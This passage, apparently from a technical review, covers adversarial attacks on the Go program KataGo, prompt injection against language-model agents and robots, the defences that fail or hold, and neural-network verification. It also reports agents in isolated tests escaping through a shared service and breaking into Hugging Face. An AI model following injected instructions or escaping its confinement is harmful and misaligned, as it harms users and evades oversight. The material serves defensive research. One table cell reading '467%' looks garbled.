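|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known attack positions, December 2023** | Gift of two stones | 91% | | | 6% |
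| | Retrained ring attacker | | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| **Known attack positions, May 2024** | Retrained ring attacker | | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | Attacker from the final round | | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| | New attacker | 81% | 4% | | 5% |
| **Vision transformer** | Retrained ring attacker | | | 78% | 467% |

For most of the attacks, these shares are lower than they might be because the defender's total includes all of KataGo's original training. The nine rounds added about 6,600 days on a single graphics processor to the 21,700 already used. The new attacker used 1,401 days, which is 5% of the combined total but 21% of what the nine rounds added.

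### Why the repairs failed, and what might work

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences generalised poorly. KataGo was trained on many rings, but the attack worked again when the size of the ring or the group of stones inside it changed. These variations look much alike to a person. An amateur can stop several of the ring attacks by capturing the weak group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. Against the new attacker from the second repair, the amateur only has to avoid filling the last empty point next to their own stones.

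The network type doesn't explain the failure, so the researchers suspect the cause is a lack of diversity in training. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots.

Other results are more hopeful. Stopping any one fixed attack took little computing power compared with finding new ones. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Faster ways of generating varied attacks could therefore let a defender train against many more of them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the defender keep learning while it is in use. Continued learning would be difficult in a medical device or a car, because the maker usually freezes the software after validating it.

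Searching more positions also helped. The new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the repaired KataGo searched eight times as many positions, and training an attacker to beat a deeper search took more compute. But the strongest attackers still won about half of their games against searches of 65,536 positions per move. A drone that must correct its course many times a second has much less time to search than a Go program.

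### Attackers and defenders of robots that evolve together

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to write attack and defence programs for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid over repeated rounds. The programs ran alongside the robots' own policies and driving software, which were not retrained. The agents saw how each contest ended, read the opponent's code and revised their own. Each experiment lasted eight generations, with five attackers facing one shared defender.

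The car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road. In the second generation, all five attacks stopped it from arriving in time. The defender then wrote a recovery program that could take over the throttle and steering, and the car reached its goal in all five contests of the third generation. But the recovery program switched itself off whenever it detected another program sending driving commands. In the fourth generation, an attacker sent such commands on purpose, and the car crashed. Over all 40 contests, the car arrived 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed 6 times.

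The humanoid had to walk 3 metres. Its defender rejected tilt readings above about 20 degrees, so an attacker raised the false tilt gradually and made the robot fall before the reading reached the limit. After the defender lowered the limit to about 13 degrees, the robot completed two of three walks. Later attackers kept other false readings just below the defender's limits. Against attacks that stopped the undefended robot, the defended robot completed 11 of 90 walks.

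The defence may even have created new weaknesses. Ten of the 40 attacks did not stop the undefended robot, but with the defence running, the robot completed only 14 of 30 walks under these ten attacks. It completed all eight walks with the defence running and no attack. Benaharon and colleagues ran each attack only once without the defence, so some of the ten may have failed by chance. They also ran each eight-generation experiment only once, on a simple task, and gave the attackers access to the robot's internal messages from the start.

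## How are agents and robots driven by language models hijacked, and what stops it?

At each step, the program that runs a language-model agent combines the developer's rules, the user's request, a list of available tools and whatever those tools have returned so far into one sequence of text. The model predicts what should come next. If it predicts a tool call, such as sending an email, the program carries it out and adds the result to the sequence. Prompt injection exploits this design, because anyone who can write a document that the agent reads can add text to the same sequence as the user's request.

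### Why instructions and data get mixed up

Ordinary computers had a similar weakness, and engineers removed much of it in hardware. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so text from an outsider can't easily run as a program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper whose contributors include researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, explains that language models have no such barrier. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to ignore instructions between them, but this only makes the model less likely to obey those instructions. Barring agents from following any instructions in outside text would also make them less useful, since an agent that looks up how to use an unfamiliar program has to follow the manual.

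Suppose an office manager asks an agent to summarise a caterer's brochure and email the summary to a colleague. Someone has added a line to the brochure asking any software that reads it to book the large meeting room for Friday. The agent calls its file-reading tool, and the program adds the whole brochure to the model's input sequence. The sequence now contains two requests, and only their wording and position show which one came from the manager. If the model treats both as part of the job, it produces a booking call. The program then confirms that the agent is allowed to book rooms and makes the booking.

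The log records an authorised agent using an authorised tool, and nobody stole a password or changed any software. The same steps could end in a payment, a changed prescription or a command to a machine.

### Robots that obey written signs

An attacker can inject instructions into a robot through its camera. Some experimental drones and vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to choose actions such as stopping or turning. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed signs could change these choices. They assumed an attacker who knew the robot's task and could send the model test images, but could not touch the robot or look inside the model.

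In the physical test, a second robotic vehicle blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to go ahead in about 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle, and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, which anyone can download, the rates were 17% without a sign, 54% with the sign on the obstacle, and 42% with it beside the obstacle. In a simulator, a drone always picked a clear roof over one covered in debris when neither had a sign. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs.

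Here the model read the sign correctly but gave it too much weight, whereas the stickers that mostly failed against commercial cars were meant to make software misread a traffic sign. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

Burbano and colleagues doubt that simple defences would work in public places. A household robot could accept instructions only from people it can identify, but a vehicle may need to obey a road worker it has never met, and it couldn't follow that worker's written instructions if its ability to read text were switched off. They tested general-purpose models on research equipment. GPT-4o is now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about newer models.

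Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, which leaves no written decision to inspect. Attacks on them don't need words. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes objects that make a robot's grasps fail when the objects are in view, both in simulation and in the real world. According to *VLA-Hijack* (2026), these models must find the robot's arm in the image before planning a movement, so its attack uses a printed patch to suggest an arm that isn't there. The average failure rate across 12 models was 64%, compared with 18% to 21% for earlier attacks.

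These figures count failed tasks. An attacker who could choose the robot's movement would be more dangerous, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a visible patch meant to push the robot towards one chosen action. The attacker can't alter the robot's instructions or software. In one version of the attack, they only need to submit images and instructions to the model and observe the movements it predicts.

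Robots that also have a memory and software tools have the same problem as the office agent. In their review of robot safety, Li and colleagues list both corrupted memories that repeatedly cause the same unsafe behaviour and tool calls that send unsafe commands to motors.

### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke work in four ways. Two target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, and the other ten target prompt injection.

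Some defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to show which text is trusted, and another method repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but attacks reworded by an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Training on examples of attacks did no better. The attack success rate against one model trained to resist injection went from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training helped only when it kept generating new attacks against the current model. The repeated repairs of KataGo used a version of that method, and new attackers still beat the repaired versions.

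Separate detectors that scan text for injections failed more than 90% of the time in three cases and 71% of the time in the fourth. The last group of defences relies on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it works and 95% of the time with that information.

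People were better attackers than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios. More than 500 contest entrants together succeeded in all of them. Real attackers rarely have that much help, so this is a demanding standard, but these defences also fail against much weaker attackers.

### AutoDojo's cheaper attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which the attacker sees only whether an injection worked. Over six rounds, the attacker uses a language model to review the earlier attempts, suggest why they failed and write a new one. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running or exactly what the user has asked for. The team tested ten defences with five models on 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, in simulated banking, workplace chat and travel settings.

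The table shows some results for two of the models. PIGuard detects and removes suspicious sentences, and DataFilter is a language model that rewrites text to remove the injected instructions. Progent and DRIFT restrict which tool calls the agent may make. CaMeL separates planning from reading.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed without an attack | GPT-4o-mini: attack success, fixed → adaptive | Claude Haiku 4.5: tasks completed without an attack | Claude Haiku 4.5: attack success, fixed → adaptive |
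|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 66.7% | 58.6% → 52.4% | 70.2% | 0.3% → 1.8% |
| **Spotlighting** | 59.6% | 51.7% → 46.8% | 70.2% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| **PIGuard** | 43.9% | 0.0% → 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| **DataFilter** | 64.9% | 12.6% → 33.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% → 1.5% |
| **Progent** | 63.2% | 8.2% → 7.7% | 63.2% | 0.0% → 0.5% |
| **DRIFT** | 49.1% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 45.6% | 0.3% → 1.5% |
| **CaMeL** | 26.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 40.4% | 0.3% → 0.5% |

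PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of the adaptive ones through. It also removed so much legitimate text that the agent completed a third fewer tasks. The adaptive attack sometimes succeeded less often than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to write something new. Real attackers don't have to, so the higher of the fixed and adaptive success rates is more realistic in each case.

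The choice of model made more difference than most of the defences. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence resisted the adaptive attack better than GPT-4o-mini did with any defence except CaMeL.

Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request leaves more of the task to be specified by a document. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into those where the user states everything, such as a new postal address; those where a document supplies the details, such as a bill to pay; and those where a document determines what to do, such as a to-do list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17%, 31% and 54% of cases, respectively. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but success rates rose in the same order for undefended agents.

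An injected instruction doesn't stand out in a to-do list, which is supposed to contain instructions. An attack placed in a bill can work without any instruction. In one run, the injected text looked like an ordinary notice of new payment details. The PIGuard filter found nothing to remove, and the agent paid the attacker.

### What the developers' figures count

AI developers report the results of their own injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The results have improved, but the tests measure different things.

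The February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the success rate of attacks depends on what the model is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

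If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The measured rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. The average failure rate over all scenarios can be low even if the agent almost always fails in a few of them.

Digital Applied (2026) quotes an adaptive-attack success rate of 0.41% in coding for Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. If 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeds, the model is far more secure. Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5, a closely related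 model, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives a low failure rate for injections typed directly into the chat, but a higher one for injections that arrive through tools and outside content. The higher rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads email or web pages.

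### How CaMeL keeps the plan away from the attacker

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, stops outside text from choosing the agent's actions, rather than trying to recognise injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts, which the caterer's brochure can illustrate.

A planning model receives only the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program to read the brochure, have it summarised, and email the summary to Priya. A separate reading model, which has no tools, processes the brochure. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and passes values between steps. The added line about the meeting room reaches only the reading model. At worst, Priya gets a summary with an odd sentence about a meeting room. The agent does not book the room, because the program contains no booking step.

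An attacker can still influence the values. Suppose the manager asks the agent to send the office budget to the contact named in the brochure. Whoever wrote the brochure now chooses the recipient, without changing the plan. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) puts it, an injection can't issue instructions to the planning model, only alter the value of a variable. To guard against this, CaMeL attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may see it. The interpreter checks these records against a set of rules before each tool call. A rule could allow the budget to go only to addresses from the company directory, so the interpreter would block this email.

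In the AutoDojo tests, attacks on CaMeL succeeded between 0% and 1.8% of the time across the five models, and adapting the attack hardly helped. All the successes were in the travel tasks. This may be because one of the attacker's goals there is to get a sentence into the agent's final answer, and CaMeL controls the agent's actions but not its wording.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL separately on 15 downloadable models, most of them small. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded, 17 of them on a single model.

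### What CaMeL costs

Agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. The share completed without an attack fell from 77% to 53% with GPT-5.4-mini, from 90% to 39% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and from 59% to 25% with the small models that Xu and colleagues tested. Many of these small models couldn't write a working program, and with one of them CaMeL had nothing to run in 68% of cases. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens, the word fragments that determine what a model costs to run.

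Some tasks don't fit the design. The planning model can't write a program for "do everything on my to-do list" without seeing the list. Ma and colleagues cite earlier results on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, in which CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. It also let no attacks through, but an agent that did nothing would get the same result. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most other defences also can't support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads. Of the 41 works it reviewed, 33 needed extra computing.

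Protecting computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen, takes a lot of computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that in a test on 17 tasks, models wrote roughly 35 times as much text with the CaMeL defense as without it.

The loss is smaller with stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Writing a correct plan in advance is a programming task, and stronger models are better at it.

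The same team found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In one test, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for a list of job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary of it to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinator and the database agent handled it as untrusted data, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three agents were running CaMeL.

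Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. In their version of the benchmark, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the fix. However, they used attacks that did not adapt to the defences, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of them with no defence. The researchers warn against treating this as immunity, because adaptive attackers in a large contest had some success against every leading model included.

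Some designs keep part of CaMeL's idea but use less compute. Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, lets the agent change something only if the user's request states whom or what the change affects, such as the recipient of a payment. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 trials, and CapLite used less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens. But it completed only 28% of tasks when there was no attack, and it doesn't control the wording of messages.

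### Should developers trust the model or limit it from outside?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs. Separate software should check every action against explicit rules, however well behaved the model seems. The paper bases this on the long record of broken model-based defences and on 11 real attacks. In one, a coding agent asked for human approval before running most commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running a simple network test, which an injection could use to leak passwords.

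The opposing view, which the paper calls dominant in the field, is that the model itself should become robust. On this view, better training would lower the attack success rate without blocking useful work. Extra reasoning at run time might also help, since a model could consider whether an instruction really came from its user. *ToolFence* (2026) describes one such defence, SecInfer, which uses additional computation to work through five candidate lines of reasoning.

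Training has made models much harder to hijack. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed similar shares of tasks with no defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded 52% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The improvement probably comes from training models specifically to resist injections, not from greater size alone, since Xu and colleagues found that larger models followed injections more often in two families of downloadable models.

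There is less evidence that extra reasoning helps. Claude Opus 4.6 was using it in the screen test where attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 79% of the time, so it did not make the model secure there. A fair test would compare the same task with and without extra reasoning.

If a defense relies on the model, an attacker can keep trying with little effort. If each malicious email has a 0.41% chance of working, about four in a thousand will succeed, and that rate could rise if someone finds a better attack. But when a correctly working interpreter runs a plan with no payment step, no number of emails can cause a payment.

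That guarantee depends on good rules, which a language model often has to write. Progent uses a model to write the agent's permissions, and when Xu and colleagues had each of their 15 models write its own permissions, attacks succeeded against 14 of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of a model's translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

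Blocking individual actions may not make the whole task safe either. Dantas and colleagues cite one study of customer-service-style transactions in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The figures may be quite different for other tasks.

Critics also say that a capable agent will eventually escape whatever confines it. During OpenAI's internal tests in 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared service for downloading software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the barriers were incomplete because nobody had restricted what the shared service could do for the agents. That explanation is fair, but the incident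 also shows how easily experienced engineers can miss an escape route. The paper accepts that complete barriers are difficult to build.

How much protection an agent needs depends on the harm an attack could cause. With Claude Haiku 4.5, adding CaMeL cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 1.8% to 0.5%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 70% to 40%. That trade-off is probably not worthwhile for an office assistant whose mistakes are easy to undo. For an agent that could injure someone, a low measured success rate isn't enough, because the next attack may work better than those tested. Training still helps by reducing how often the outside limits have to stop an attack, and those limits reduce task completion less for stronger models.

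### What least privilege means for a robot

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its current task. The office agent would have been able to read one brochure and email one person, but not to use the room-booking system, so the added line could not have caused a booking.

A warehouse robot sent to fetch a box from aisle 4 needs permission to drive to that aisle, lift one box and bring it back, but not to enter the loading bay, open an outside door or change its own speed limit. Software or hardware outside the language model should enforce these limits and remove the permissions when the job ends. Otherwise, an injection that hijacks the model could also make it lift the limits.

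Permissions are harder to define for movements than for emails. An email rule can list approved recipients, but a robot must move forward in almost every task, and whether that is safe depends on who is in front of it. The signs in the CHAI experiments made the model choose an ordinary permitted action at the wrong moment, and removing that action would have left the robot unable to work.

A fixed plan would not have prevented this either. Suppose the drone's plan is to inspect two roofs and land on the safer one. The sign adds no step to the plan, but it changes which roof the drone selects as safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL's separation of plan and data does not block it.

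Recording where each value came from could help prevent hijacking. A rule might require that "the path is clear" come from a distance sensor and never from words in a camera image. This works only if the robot's software keeps distance readings separate from camera input. When one model processes several inputs together, current methods have to assume that its output depends on all of them, so the record for a decision would list every sensor.

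A vision-language-action model turns images into movements and may not produce a separate plan or statement about the path that can be checked. In that case, limits can only be enforced on the movements themselves, by capping speed and force, keeping the robot inside a permitted area, and having a separate safety monitor override commands that would cause a collision.

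## What can be proved about a neural network that controls something?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Each repair of the Go program KataGo stopped the known attacks, but then someone trained a new one that worked. A proof avoids this cycle because it covers every input in the set, including those nobody has tried.

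A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a property that must hold for every input in the set. A verification tool returns either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates it. The tool may also run out of time before finding either.

### A proof by hand

Suppose a drone has two altimeters, and a tiny network scores how well they agree. The readings x₁ and x₂, on a suitable scale, both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes

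h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = 1 − h₁ − h₂.

The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many neural networks consist of weighted sums with ReLUs between them. The property to prove is that y is at least 0.7 for all allowed readings.

Bound propagation carries the range of the inputs through the network one operation at a time. The simplest version uses intervals. The difference between the readings lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2, and y is at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. This bound is correct but too low to prove the property, because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if both could be 0.2 at once. No readings give 0.6, since h₁ is positive only when x₁ is larger and h₂ only when x₂ is larger.

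Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.8. The other case gives the same bound by symmetry. The two cases cover every allowed input, which proves the property. If the requirement had been y ≥ 0.85, the search would have found a counterexample at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, where y is 0.8.

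Better bounds reduce the need to split. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.1. So h₁ is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, and h₂ is at most 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1. Adding these limits cancels the readings and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2, which proves y ≥ 0.8 without any splitting. In a larger network, the gaps between such lines and the true values accumulate from layer to layer, so the best tools use linear bounds first and split where the bounds are too loose.

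### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Once we fix which ReLUs output zero and which pass their input through, a network reduces to linear equations, and standard software can check the property. Checking every combination is difficult because their number grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

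*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, introduced a tool that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. The tool searches for a counterexample. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), it solves the linear equations first and puts off the ReLUs, many of which it often never has to deal with. In the altimeter example, it might start from h₁ = h₂ = 0.2, which would break the requirement. It would split into cases only after finding that no readings produce both values.

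The researchers tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. A network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The researchers checked ten properties, one of which is that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 queries.

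The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool needed less than three seconds for most. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware. The properties held in 139 cases, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47.

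### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. When tools gave conflicting results, the one that reported a violation had to produce a valid counterexample.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois, won the competition, as it had in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, and it answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months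 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679.

The organisers also entered a deliberately simple program, SuperSimple, which attacks the network and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It answered 46% of the queries, so basic methods were enough for nearly half of them.

The winner's 94% is a poor guide to what tools can prove about a typical network, because almost a third of the queries concerned small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN answered all of those. The next table shows its results on four other groups of queries.

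| Networks | Parameters | Property proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ACAS Xu** | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| **VGG-16, a large image classifier** | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| **Small vision transformers** | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| **Traffic-sign classifiers** | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Some VGG-16 queries let only one pixel change, which makes the input set small, while the transformer set excludes queries that a simple method could answer. For the traffic-sign queries, no tool proved that the classification stays the same when every pixel can change by between 1 and 15 brightness levels.

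A proof can also cover a set of inputs too small to matter much in practice. In a benchmark for indoor robots, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 queries about camera movement, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. It classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and a tool could prove that it would still classify 66.0% correctly under any such change. For a classifier trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

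### Can the tools be wrong?

Verification tools have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none.

A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT, which placed tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because no other tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most queries with known counterexamples. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but its score is weak evidence of that. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

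Rounding is another problem, because most tools assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. Suppose the altimeter network must satisfy y ≥ 0.8 and does so in exact arithmetic. In the common 32-bit number format, a computer stores readings of 0.6 and 0.4 as about 0.60000002 and 0.40000001. It then calculates y as 0.79999995, which is below 0.8.

Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of this kind, so two tools could both be marked correct even if one proved a property and the other "disproved" it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly inside the set, which would rule out the reading of 0.60000002. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly broke the property, any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output was within 0.0001 of breaking it, the counterexample earned points but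 did not count against a claimed proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard software also rounds, so the verdict on a very close case can still depend on how the network is run.

A safety engineer can avoid most of these disputes by proving more than the system needs. The altimeter proof gives 0.8 where the requirement is 0.7, and rounding errors in such a small network are far smaller than the difference. The engineer can also verify the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of network code with known correct verdicts for testing tools that do this.

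### From one decision to a whole run

Verifying single decisions doesn't establish that a whole flight is safe, because each action changes the next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the prototype's networks in a closed loop, where their advisories move the aircraft and the new positions become the next inputs. By working backwards from unsafe states, it showed that the prototype was unsafe.

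Most tools calculate reachable sets, working forward in time from a set of starting states. At each time step, they bound every action the network could choose, then use equations of motion to bound every state that could follow. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, every run from the starting set is safe for the period covered.

These sets can grow far larger than the true range. Suppose a drone is within 1 metre of its target height, and its controller corrects half of the error at each step. After ten steps, the drone is within about 1 millimetre of the target. But a tool that treats the error and the correction as unrelated intervals adds ±0.5 metres to ±1 metre at the first step and gets ±1.5 metres. After ten steps, it calculates a range of about ±58 metres. More careful tools track how the correction depends on the error, or split the starting set into smaller pieces.

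Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four such tools on 12 control problems. In one problem, a car with a neural cruise controller follows another car at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind. The leading car then slows down. All four tools proved that the follower keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, and did so within about three seconds of computing time.

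It was much harder to prove that a small quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, climbs to its target height and stays there during a five-second flight. One tool took 33 seconds. Another split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, and a third succeeded only with a starting set a hundred times narrower in each dimension. No tool solved a 40-second spacecraft docking problem in full, although simulated flights looked stable. The controllers in this comparison had at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than many networks that tools can analyse one decision at a time.

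Training can also make these proofs easier. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of possible states instead of single states.

### Proofs without a time limit

A reachable set covers only the time steps that the tool has calculated. A barrier certificate can cover a run of any length. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

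- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the next state also has B ≤ 0.

The system starts on the safe side of the barrier, and no step can take it across. In the drone example, x is the height error in metres, and any error above 2 metres is unsafe. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 works as a barrier. B is at most 0 when the drone starts within 1 metre of its target, and it is positive for every unsafe error. Halving an error of at most 1 metre leaves the error below 1 metre, so B stays negative.

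A Lyapunov certificate is a function V that proves the system returns to its target. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the same drone, V(x) = x² works because each step halves the error x, which divides V by four.

For a complicated controller, engineers can train a second neural network to serve as B or V. Training doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold, so a verification tool has to check them. VNN-COMP included 12 queries about barrier-style certificates for simple control tasks. Unlike most other queries in the competition, each of these covers every state within the task's limits. Three tools answered all 12, proving six of the trained certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six. These failures would have been easy to miss in ordinary simulation.

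The competition also included 80 queries about Lyapunov certificates for a neural controller that flies a simplified quadrotor. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, each with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The next best tool solved nine.

### Certifying a policy by adding noise

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for these tools, because it only needs to run the network many times. The system makes many copies of an observation, adds random noise to each, and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If the policy strongly favours that action, a small change to the observation can't alter the outcome of the vote. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of the change that the vote can withstand as

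r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the winning action's probability, and p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose a drone must choose between climbing, holding and descending, and an attacker can shift its altimeter reading by up to 5 metres. If the policy chooses to climb for all 1,000 copies of a reading with added noise of σ = 2 metres, then by the rule of three, the probability of climbing is at least 0.997, with 95% confidence, and that of any other action is at most 0.003. The formula gives r = 5.5 metres, which is more than 5 metres, so the attacker can't change this decision.

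If every decision in a flight has such a certificate, the attacker can't change the flight. But each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which is too high for a flight of 100 decisions. For 95% confidence in the whole flight, each certificate needs 99.95% confidence, and r falls to 4.9 metres, just short of the required 5. Using 2,000 copies raises r to 5.3 metres.

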